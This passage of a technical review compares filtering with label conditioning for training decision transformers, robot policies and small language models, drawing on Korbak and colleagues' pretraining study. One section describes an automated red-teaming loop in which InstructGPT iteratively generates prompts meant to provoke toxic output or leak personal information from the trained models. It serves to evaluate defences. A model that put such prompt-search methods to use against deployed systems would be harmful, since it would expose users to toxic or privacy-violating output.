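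*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) described this problem for decision transformers and similar models. In its version, one of the gambles also has a payoff of 1 half the time, although it averages −2.5. Asking for a payoff of exactly 1 no longer isolates the safe action, because a third of the episodes with that payoff are gambles. A model that imitates all the episodes with that payoff averages −0.17.

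They also proved when a conditional model can reliably achieve the outcome its label specifies. The label must give no information about how the environment responded beyond what the agent's actions already reveal. A payoff of 10 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble won. Paster and colleagues point out that filtering for high reward has the same flaw, since every gamble left in the data is one that won.

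One remedy is to label each trajectory with the average return of trajectories that show similar behaviour. A network sorts the trajectories into groups, and training penalises any grouping that helps to predict how the environment responded. In the example, every gamble is labelled −3.5, including the winning ones, and every safe action is labelled 1, so a request for a return of 1 produces only safe actions. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the grouping the network happens to find.

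The support company's outcome labels have the same weakness. An agent who guesses at a fix and happens to be right gets a "resolved" label, and the model learns to guess in some chats. A reviewer who grades each reply using only the conversation up to that point avoids this, because the customer's later messages can't affect the grade.

### Conditions for reaching the best behaviour

Russo's theorem promises improvement, and a model can improve a great deal and still be far from the best possible behaviour. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, asked when conditioning on a return (the total reward of a trajectory) produces a nearly optimal agent. They proved that it does so under three conditions:

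- From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded trajectories earn exactly the return that the developer will request.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that the reward or the next situation departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε at each step.
- The request falls by the reward already earned. An agent that should earn 10 and has earned 3 must now receive a request for 7.

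For tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the trajectories earn the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 10. If the environment is fully deterministic and the developer requests the best achievable return, the agent is optimal as long as the data contain that return, but the developer has to know what that return is.

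Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a little randomness in outcomes greatly harms conditioning. In one version, the better action succeeds 99% of the time, but the recorded agents choose it only 1% of the time. Otherwise they choose an action that succeeds 1% of the time. Each action therefore produces half of the successes, so an agent conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, up from about 2% in the data, but always choosing the better action would give 99%.

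Rare returns are a problem even without randomness. The share α can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, because a high return may require many good choices in a row. In one deterministic example with H steps, the number of trajectories needed to learn the better first action grows roughly as 10^(H/2), or about ten billion for 20 steps.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

The data can contain every step of a good solution without containing a trajectory that combines them. Suppose one group of support agents diagnoses the customer's problem in half of its chats but always ends the chat without fixing it. Another group takes over chats in which someone has already diagnosed the problem, and always fixes it. A good assistant would do both. But no transcript that begins with the customer's first message ends in success, so neither filtering nor conditioning on the outcome gives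 the model a successful example of how to begin.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that return conditioning cannot combine trajectories in general, even with unlimited data. Dynamic programming can, because it calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that follow. It assigns a high value to a chat with a known fault because the second group fixes the fault. Finding the fault is then a good action, even though every chat in which the first group found a fault ended badly.

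Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. One dataset contained paths leading away from the start and separate paths leading to the goal. A return-conditioned network that received only the current situation did almost as well as dynamic programming. A decision transformer, which also received the path so far, failed because no recorded path from the start turned towards the goal. When they added paths from the start in a distracting direction, the simpler network failed too, because it had relied on copying the usual behaviour near the start, which no longer led the right way.

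Russo's theorem requires the model to see the full history when several people produced the data, but this has the drawback of making it harder for the model to join the beginning of one person's demonstration to the end of another's.

Developers can instead do the combining through the labels. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learns from its own attempts and imperfect human corrections. A separate network estimates the value of each situation, partly from its own estimates for later situations, and these values determine whether each short sequence of actions gets a good or a bad label. Labels like these would credit the support agents who found the fault, and the company could use the labels for either filtering or conditioning.

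### Which limits filtering shares

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analysed filtering that keeps the highest-scoring fraction of trajectories and imitates them. This method also requires a nearly deterministic environment, and enough trajectories from each starting situation must pass the threshold. The shortfall below the threshold has the same bound, but α now measures that coverage. Filtering on returns is therefore as vulnerable to luck and as unable to combine trajectories as conditioning is, and it can need an enormous dataset when good trajectories are rare.

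A developer can ask a conditional model for a return that no trajectory in the data earned, and the theory doesn't cover what the model will do then. Filtering avoids this problem because it only keeps existing trajectories. A conditional model also has to learn how behaviour varies with the return, which may take a larger network.

Even so, Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better than filtering when the low-scoring trajectories still contain useful information about how to act.

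## Evidence from simulated control and robots

In simulated control tasks, the reward serves as the label, and researchers can easily compare filtering with conditioning by running each trained agent many times and measuring its reward. Bad demonstrations in these tasks usually come from unskilled agents, such as a walking robot that falls over, rather than from agents that pursue a goal the developer rejects.

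### The decision transformer

The best-known conditional method in this field is the decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues built on the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A transformer takes a sequence of items and predicts the next one. Chen and colleagues wrote each recorded trajectory as a sequence that repeats three items at every step:

R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

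Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action that the recorded agent took, and R_t is the return-to-go, the total reward still to come:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

The return-to-go is the quality label. It is unknown while a trajectory is under way but easy to compute from a finished recording. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent looks for the shortest path to a goal through a set of linked points and receives a reward of −1 at every point other than the goal. A random walk that reaches the goal in four steps has a return-to-go of −4 at the start, then −3, −2 and −1. A walk that takes nine steps starts at −9.

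In training, the network receives stretches of K steps. At each situation s_t, it predicts the action a_t from that situation, the return-to-go just before it and everything earlier in the stretch. For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a video game, the loss is −log of the probability the network gave the recorded action, as in behaviour cloning. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, so the network outputs a single average action instead of the distribution p(a|s,good). Training the network to predict situations and returns as well did not improve its performance.

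At deployment, the developer chooses a target return, usually one that a skilled agent would earn, and supplies it as R_1. The network outputs an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new situation, and the program subtracts the reward from the target:

R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t

In the path example, a target of −4 becomes −4 − (−1) = −3 after one step. The loop continues until the episode ends. Without the subtraction, the target would still be −4 when the agent was one step from the goal, and the recordings that match that target from there are walks that took a detour.

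Chen and colleagues found that the agent's returns rose and fell with the targets they set, and that low targets reliably produced poor play. In some Atari games, the agent could also respond to a target higher than any return in the data.

### Imitating only the best trajectories

Chen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer might simply be copying the best part of its data, so they compared it with percentile behaviour cloning, which filters by a return threshold. They ranked the recorded episodes by return, kept the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the steps, and cloned those.

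The decision transformer and cloning the top 10% of the data scored about the same on average across eight datasets of recordings from simulated bodies. Six datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection, and show bodies that run, hop or walk. Chen and colleagues generated the other two from a reaching task. A score of 100 matches an expert. The decision transformer averaged 54.9, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, and cloning everything averaged 39.5. (The paper prints 56.1 for the decision transformer, but its eight scores average 54.9.) The decision transformer beat every version of cloning only on the two datasets from Hopper, a one-legged robot. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can find the best percentage only by running the trained agents, which isn't always possible, but the fixed 10% cut did as well on average as the decision transformer.

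The result on Atari was very different. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps for each game, 1% of those a learning agent had recorded. They scaled the scores so that 100 matches a professional player's score.

| Game | Decision transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
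| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In every game, all three filters did worse than imitating all the data. The agent in the last column had the same network as the decision transformer and lacked only the return label, so the label seems to account for the rise from 138.9 to 267.5 on Breakout. But each score is an average of only three runs, and the decision transformer's Breakout scores had a standard deviation of 97.5. On Qbert, the decision transformer did no better than plain imitation.

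The decision transformer also relied on seeing earlier steps. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the current step, its score fell to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that these earlier steps help the network identify which of the many recorded policies produced the actions it is predicting.

### Filtering when reward comes only at the end

Many tasks give no reward until the end, when the robot has either succeeded or failed. Chen and colleagues simulated this on Hopper by moving each episode's whole reward to its last step. On one dataset, the score of conservative Q-learning, a standard method that uses dynamic programming, fell from 111 to 9. The decision transformer stayed at about 107, and percentile cloning scored about 103.

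Sparse rewards therefore looked like a natural use for the decision transformer. A later comparison supported this, because the decision transformer beat both plain cloning and conservative Q-learning, but it left out filtering. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison with a filter in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They used nine D4RL datasets, from three simulated bodies with three kinds of recording each:

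- "Medium" data come from one agent that scores about a third as much as an expert.
- "Medium-replay" data contain what an agent recorded while it was learning to reach that level.
- "Medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.

They moved all the reward to the last step and kept only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. They trained a small two-layer network on those trajectories by ordinary behaviour cloning. They also trained a decision transformer on the same filtered data, to test whether decision transformers gain anything from the trajectories that the filter removed. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

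| Data | Plain cloning | Decision transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision transformer on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Medium-replay | 14.6 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-expert | 47.7 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| All nine datasets | 38.7 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

Filtered cloning beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but on Hopper's medium-replay data filtered cloning scored 93.5 and the decision transformer 71.6, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

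The second test used Robomimic, a collection of recordings from a simulated robot arm. The two tasks were lifting a cube and putting a can in its container. The demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning agents saved at different stages of training, and most of them failed. The filter kept only the successes, 244 of 1,500 trajectories for the cube and 716 of 3,900 for the can. On average, plain cloning succeeded 45% of the time, the decision transformer 86%, filtered cloning 89% and the decision transformer on filtered data 91%. These figures are the best results each method reached during training, so they overstate how well all the methods perform.

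Omori and colleagues explain the similar results much as the derivation in the previous section does, since a reward of 0 or 1 at the end makes the return-to-go a plain good/bad label. They suggest that the decision transformer did slightly worse because of overfitting or poor credit assignment (working out which actions led to the reward).

The D4RL average of 72.9 is the only figure suggesting that the decision transformer learned something from the bad trajectories. It lost 2.5 points without them, and Omori and colleagues conclude that it can learn from both good and bad trajectories. This is weak evidence. Most of the loss comes from one dataset, the medium-expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot, where the score fell from 93.7 to 78.2 and the filtered runs had a standard deviation of 20.4. Without that dataset, the average loss is 0.9 points. The decision transformer did worse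 on six datasets after filtering, but each difference was less than twice its standard error.

Even if the loss is real, it does not show that the bad trajectories held information the good ones lacked. The small network learned from the same filtered data and had the highest average of all. The transformer has about twice as many parameters, so a tenth of the data may have been too little for it. Omori and colleagues did not train the small network on all the data with the return as an extra input, which would have shown whether the bad trajectories help a network that needs less data.

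### Robots that learn from marked actions

The labels described so far depend on the total reward that followed an action. Newer robot systems base them on a learned estimate of whether each action helped. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses this approach because it is easy to train a robot that succeeds half the time but very hard to train one that succeeds every time and works at human speed.

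*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The training data include human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took control when it went wrong.

RECAP first trains a value function, a separate network that predicts from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until the robot completes the task. The value V of a situation is minus that number, before scaling. For a stretch of N steps that each cost 1, the advantage is

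A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 300 more steps, and 50 steps later the prediction is 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot gained 30 steps compared with its usual progress. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would be −70.

Each training example includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model trains on all the actions and receives the positive text at deployment. A successful episode can contain both labels. In a laundry recording that ended well, the advantage was negative when the robot's arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt.

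Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, give the training loss as

−log π_θ(a|s) − α log π_θ(a|s,label)

where α sets the weight of the labelled term. The other term is plain imitation, so the model also learns to act without a label, as guidance requires. They found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold than by using strong guidance, which can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

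The developers first trained the value function and the robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. They then trained a specialist for each task and improved it through one or more rounds of practice. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled boxes for use in a factory.

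We can't tell how much of these gains came from keeping bad actions, because each round also added new attempts and human corrections. Amin and colleagues called weighted regression, which gives low-advantage actions less weight in the loss, a kind of filtered imitation, and objected that it discards or down-weights much of the data. To test whether the discarded actions matter, an experiment has to compare filtering with conditioning, using the same labels for both.

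### When labels are wrong or have no effect

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIGN* that, with this approach, the label may be wrong or the network may learn to ignore it.

A label from a value function depends on the difference between two estimates, and small errors in either can push the result across the threshold. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label directly. It takes two frames from a recording and predicts whether the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. They trained it on ordinary demonstrations, where later frames nearly always show more progress, then applied it to pairs of frames 50 apart in the mixed data. If the later frame did not seem to show enough progress, they labelled the action as bad.

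Text labels also affect the robot's movements only indirectly, because they must first pass through the part of the model that processes images and language. Wang and colleagues measured the label's effect by changing only the label and comparing the predicted movements. Text labels changed the movements less consistently than labels supplied directly to the part of the model that generates the movements. In ALIGN, the label adjusts how signals are scaled in every layer of that part.

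They tested the method on two tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. The data for each task contained 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately failed once or twice before succeeding. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts.

| Training | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
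| Conditioning, labels in the style of RECAP | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Conditioning, ALIGN labels as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Conditioning, ALIGN labels in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

With 30 attempts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%, so the neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues say that the results do not prove that each improvement helps independently. The third row tests their own reproduction of RECAP's labelling, not Physical Intelligence's model. This reproduction marked a fixed 30% of the actions as bad, while the ALIGN classifier marked only 4.0% to 5.7% of frames, so the two runs differed in the amount of data marked as well as the accuracy of the marking.

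A robot can ignore text even when it needs the information to succeed. In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained one model on three tasks and named the task in the instruction. The model never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung a key. When they also supplied the task's identity through the ALIGN route, it unscrewed the cap in 73% of attempts and hung the key in 50%.

*ROVE* deals with human corrections, a different source of wrong labels. When an operator takes over a humanoid robot mid-mistake, the operator's pose rarely matches the robot's. The operator often hesitates or pulls the robot's hand back before making progress. A baseline that treated every human correction as good did worse than a model trained only on the original demonstrations on both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. The baseline's movements were also often hesitant.

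ROVE divides each correction into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and places a penalty at the boundary. It also makes the value function optimistic. During training, targets above the current estimate get a weight of 0.7 and those below it get 0.3, so the estimate moves towards the better outcomes in the data. Clumsy corrections and failures would pull an ordinary average lower.

Success varied with the length and placement of the labels. On the whiteboard task, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials when each label covered 16 steps and in 65% when it covered 50. With 50-step labels, moving the penalty to the start of the human takeover reduced success further, to 50%, because the operator's hesitation then counted as part of the recovery. Each setting had only 20 trials, so each drop represents three trials. Over three rounds of practice and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80%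 on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster.

### Filtering and conditioning on the same labels

Wang and colleagues used a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door, to compare filtering directly with conditioning. Both methods used the labels from the ALIGN classifier. In 50 attempts per method, plain imitation of the mixed data succeeded 34% of the time. Filtering out the frames labelled bad, only 5.7% of the total, raised this to 76%, while conditioning reached 86%.

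Filtering therefore achieved most of the improvement. The difference between 76% and 86% is five attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The conditioned robot was also faster when it succeeded, averaging 43 seconds instead of 50. Conditioning on RECAP-style labels reached only 64%, even with the label in every layer, so the source of the labels mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Every training trajectory ended in success, so this experiment tests brief mistakes that the operator corrected, not complete failures.

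ROVE's data included failures. Its researchers filtered the recordings with the same value function and cloned what remained. Conditioning had a higher average success rate over the two tasks, which they attribute partly to its use of bad examples. But the conditional model also used guidance at deployment, moving each action away from what it predicted under the negative label. An ordinary filtered model can't do this because it has no negative-label prediction. The bad examples may have helped by making this guidance possible, and the experiment does not separate that effect from what the model learned under the positive label.

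Bad demonstrations are most useful when filtering leaves too little data to learn the task, and the amount needed depends on the task. In the Atari games, the top 10% contained 50,000 steps, and the agents that cloned it played badly. In D4RL's medium-replay datasets, the top 10% contained only about 2,500 to 40,000 steps. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests on the three running and hopping robots, agents that cloned those steps scored 60.6 on average, compared with 62.0 for the decision transformer.

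A likely reason is that an Atari agent has to learn to interpret screen images, which it can learn from a poor player's games as well as from a good player's. The D4RL agents instead receive a short list of body measurements. In an even simpler task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed only about 3% of the time. An agent that cloned only the successful episodes opened the door in 69.9% of trials, compared with 71.8% for the decision transformer. With 10,000 episodes, the figures were 95.1% and 94.6%.

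Where the good trajectories were enough, keeping the bad ones mainly added training time. In Omori and colleagues' tests, the decision transformer took about three times as long to train as filtered cloning and did slightly worse on average. Part of the extra time comes from its larger network, and a developer could avoid that part by conditioning a small network instead.

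## The 2023 comparison in language-model pretraining

Language models get most of their training in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text from the web and other large collections. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with conditional training in this phase. Later work builds on their experiment. For example, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replaced the good and bad labels with hundreds of descriptive features in a model with 3 billion parameters.

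The 2023 models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, which is very small by today's standards. Each started from random weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the most efficient amount for a model of that size according to the scaling laws Korbak and colleagues used. Every method had the same token budget, so filtering did not shorten training.

### Three kinds of unwanted text

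The study had three tasks, each with an automatic scorer. In the first, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. In the second, a program called Scrubadub counted detections of personal information per character. It detected email addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers and the names of people, places and organisations, so a mention of Paris could count as personal information. In the third, a program counted violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, per character of code. The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

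Korbak and colleagues call the scorer's output the misalignment score, where lower is better. The table shows how they turned it into labels. Conditional training labelled single sentences or lines of code, while filtering kept or discarded whole documents.

| Task | Segments that got the good token | Documents that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxicity probability of at most 0.00056 | Average below 0.00078 |
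| Personal information | No detections | Average below about one detection per 3,500 characters |
| Python style | No violations | Average below about one violation per 420 characters |

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Korbak and colleagues said that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token and all the others got the bad token. This presumably refers to the toxicity task, since the other two tasks gave the good token to every clean segment. The bad token therefore marked mostly harmless text in that task. Korbak and colleagues also said that the model tended to produce toxic text when given the bad token, though not always, and that they had not systematically compared its abilities under the two tokens.

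### The training objectives

Write x for a document, x_1 to x_n for its segments (sentences or lines) and m(x_i) for the misalignment score of segment i. Ordinary pretraining makes log π_θ(x) as large as possible, summed over all documents. Filtering uses the same objective for some documents and ignores the rest:

log π_θ(x) if [m(x_1) + … + m(x_n)] / n < t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the threshold. In practice, Korbak and colleagues deleted the documents that failed and repeated the others until the network had processed its 3.32 billion tokens. They said on LessWrong that the filter kept the best-scoring 25%, so the network went through the surviving documents about four times.

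Because the filter uses the average, it can discard a long document over one bad sentence. Suppose Detoxify gives one sentence in a 50-sentence document a toxicity probability of 0.9 and the others almost zero. The average is 0.018, which is 23 times the threshold, so the filter discards all 50 sentences. Conditional training would put the bad token on the toxic sentence and keep the whole document.

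In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this difference an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering below the document level would have required further changes to let the model generate full documents. The mismatch matters because Korbak and colleagues also found that conditional training worked substantially better with a token on every segment than with one on the whole document. Conditional training had the more precise labels, so the experiment does not show how well an equally precise filter, such as loss masking, would have performed.

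The experiment also tested three methods that neither delete documents nor add labels. Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual but pushes down the probability of every token in a bad segment. For each of those tokens, it adds this term to the objective:

α log(1 − π_θ(token | earlier text))

The term is close to zero when the network gives the token a low probability, and it becomes a large penalty as that probability approaches 1. The weight α sets its strength. The term penalises harmless words in a bad sentence in the same way as an insult. For toxicity, the threshold for a bad segment was 0.00078, so the method penalised the words of any sentence that the classifier gave even a 0.1% chance of being toxic.

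Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment but multiplies its part of the objective by exp(−m(x_i)/β). This acts as a soft filter, and it was very weak for toxicity, where β = 1. A sentence with a Detoxify score of 1, the maximum, still had e^(−1), or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but its weights depend on the advantage, which here is the reward minus the network's own estimate of it.

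### Control tokens in training and generation

In conditional training, Korbak and colleagues inserted a control token c_i before each segment and trained the network on the resulting sequence:

log π_θ(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …, c_n, x_n)

By the chain rule of probability, this equals

Σ_i log π_θ(x_i | c_1, x_1, …, c_i) + Σ_i log π_θ(c_i | c_1, x_1, …, x_{i−1})

The first sum trains the network to predict text from the label, as in the earlier formula for conditional training. The second trains it to predict the label, so after each sentence it estimates whether the next sentence in such a document would be good or bad, and it can write that label itself.

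This is a problem at deployment. The developer starts the text with the good token, but if 95% of the training sentences had the bad token, the network will probably write a bad token before its second sentence and then continue with the kind of text that was labelled bad. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of certain tokens to zero during generation. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both tokens, so only the first sentence had a label. For Python style, they blocked only the bad token, so the network could still write a good token before each new line, and they deleted these tokens from the finished code.

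They also left a random 1% of sentences without a token during training. This slightly improved their main measure of ability and had a negligible effect on alignment. They suggest that it helped because the test text had no control tokens inside it, and such text would otherwise have been unfamiliar to the network. The same problem arises when the model generates more than one sentence with both tokens blocked, because the second sentence then follows the first without a token, which happened at only about 1% of sentence boundaries in training.

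### How much unwanted text remained

To measure alignment, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model without a prompt and averaged their misalignment scores. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. These scores are average probabilities from the classifier, not the proportion of samples that were toxic. The worst samples improved by a similar factor, so conditional training did not only make mild text milder.

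Filtering had the best or second-best misalignment score on every task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. Scores under both filtering and conditional training fell throughout training without clearly levelling off. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression reduced the scores only slightly. For toxicity, a likely reason is the weight of 37%, which meant the network still imitated the toxic sentences considerably. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity significantly but had little effect on the other two tasks.

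The main measure of ability was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and averaged

log [p_GPT-3(x) / π_θ(x)]

A low value means the small model also assigns high probability to GPT-3's text. For code, they used Codex, a related model trained on programs. They then looked for methods on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method was better on one of the two measures without being worse on the other. Conditional training was the only method with labels or scores that was on the frontier in all three tasks. On toxicity, it was best on both measures. One figure caption says it was also strictly best on Python style, but the main text says filtering had the lower misalignment score there. Filtering reduced ability more than any other method on personal information and Python style.

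Some of that loss may come from how it was measured. GPT-3 and Codex were conventionally pretrained on ordinary text and code, so their samples contain names and untidy lines of code. A model that has learned to avoid these gives the samples a lower probability even if it is just as capable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained as GPT-3 was, so they also ran standard tests.

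### Results on standard tests

On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs that work, ordinary pretraining did better than most of the alternatives. When a model had 100 attempts at each problem, only filtering matched it. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either of the weighted methods, and unlikelihood training had the lowest scores. Filtering was therefore the best of the alternatives at producing working code, although the filtered model was furthest from Codex by KL divergence. For a developer who wants tidy, working programs, the results on this task favour filtering.

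The results on ordinary language favour conditional training, though by less than the KL divergence suggests. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary pretraining in both the toxicity and the personal-information tasks. Most other methods were less accurate, especially in the toxicity task, where unlikelihood training did very badly.

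Korbak and colleagues also trained each model further on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model classifies text in these tasks instead of writing it, so the scores measure how useful its internal representations are. The table gives the average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
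|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0, and a network without any pretraining scored 53.4. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model trained conditionally learns from all the text, including the undesirable parts, without imitating those parts at deployment. The scores fit that explanation but support it only weakly. Conditional training beat filtering by 0.4 points in one task and 1.1 in the other, while scores typically varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between repeated runs of the further training. These runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they don't capture variation between pretraining runs. Discarding three quarters of the documents reduced performance surprisingly little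 at this scale.

The weighted methods' low scores on the toxicity task may be due mostly to batch size rather than to how they use the labels. On that task, both weighted methods used batches of 1,024 examples, while conditional training and filtering used batches of 64. All the methods trained on the same number of tokens, so the weighted methods made only a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-information task, all the methods used batches of 64, and the two weighted methods scored 70.1 and 72.7. Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes separately for each method by comparing training losses.

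Conditional training, and filtering to a lesser extent, also reduced the diversity of the models' vocabulary across samples, as is natural when a model imitates only part of the data. Within a single sample, these models repeated words about as rarely as the ordinary model did. Models trained with the other three methods had normal diversity but repeated words slightly more. None of the changes was large.

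### Prompts chosen by an adversary

Samples generated without a prompt are weak evidence of how a model responds to someone trying to provoke it. Korbak and colleagues automated the search for provoking prompts with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They started with a collection of prompts and scored each by how badly the target model responded. They then showed InstructGPT some of the prompts, favouring those that had worked best, and asked it for more. They added the new prompts to the collection and ran this process for ten rounds. They repeated the whole search ten times for each model and task.

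Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds, the conditional model's responses had average scores up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Its success on toxicity may be partly due to damage to the model's general language ability, since the model scored very poorly on LAMBADA in the same task.

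For every method, responses worsened from round to round, with no clear plateau after ten. A more persistent adversary would probably have found more effective prompts. The averages also hide some individual failures. On toxicity, the most effective prompt listed against the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal information, the most effective prompt against the conditional model, a list of similar email addresses, produced a higher score (0.058) than the most effective one against the ordinary model (0.036). The conditional model leaked less over the whole collection of prompts but still continued an obvious pattern.

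In these tests, the good token always came before the adversary's prompt, and the model could not write the bad token. The adversary was therefore attacking the aligned mode and could not request the misaligned one directly.

### Labels from the start and labels added later

Developers usually pretrain a model on unlabelled text and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this order by training models in the ordinary way for 50% or 90% of the run, then switching to one of the five alternative methods for the rest. The conditional model trained with labels from the start had a lower misalignment score than all of these models, usually by a large margin.

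| Training with labels or scores | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
| Last 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| Last 10%, about 330 million tokens | 0.0023 |

The paper gives three different lengths for the shortest run: 300 million tokens in the description of the set-up, 330 million in the figures, and 3.3 billion in the sentence reporting the score of 0.0023. The last must be an error, because 3.3 billion is the length of the whole training run, including the unlabelled part. A tenth of 3.32 billion is 332 million, so the figures are probably right. The paper also describes early labelling as "two to three times more effective" than the shortest run, but 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013.

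The models with early labels also resisted adversarial prompts better on toxicity and personal information. On personal information, the model with early labels reached only after ten rounds of attacks the score that a model with late labels had after one.

Korbak and colleagues explain these results with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They point to research showing that language models tend to retain their training data even as they learn new tasks, and that larger models retain more. If so, late correction could become less effective as models grow. They say they have no strong evidence for the hypothesis.

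Part of the gap has two simpler explanations. First, the models with early labels had more labelled text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of labelling early from the effect of having more labels. Second, when Korbak and colleagues added control tokens to a trained model that had never seen them, its alignment and ability both dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens. In a run of 330 million tokens, a model with late control tokens therefore spent nearly a third of the run recovering.

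This setback may also partly explain why conditioning did poorly in Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which added its toxicity tokens only after pretraining. Filtering avoids the problem because it introduces no new tokens.

The comparison does not cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Korbak and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning but left it out because its results were not competitive with the other methods. They expected pretraining with labels to need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant, but suggested that such pretraining could reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed afterwards. Labelling a whole pretraining dataset is expensive, although a small classifier lowers the cost and developers can reuse the labels in later training runs.

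### Surface properties and goals

Each program that scored the finished models had also labelled their training data. If Detoxify misses a kind of insult, the insult gets the good token in training and a good score in the evaluation. The reported reductions therefore show that the models learned what the scorers measure, and an independent judge might have found smaller reductions. Korbak and colleagues also used these scores and the KL divergence to choose the threshold and other settings for each method.

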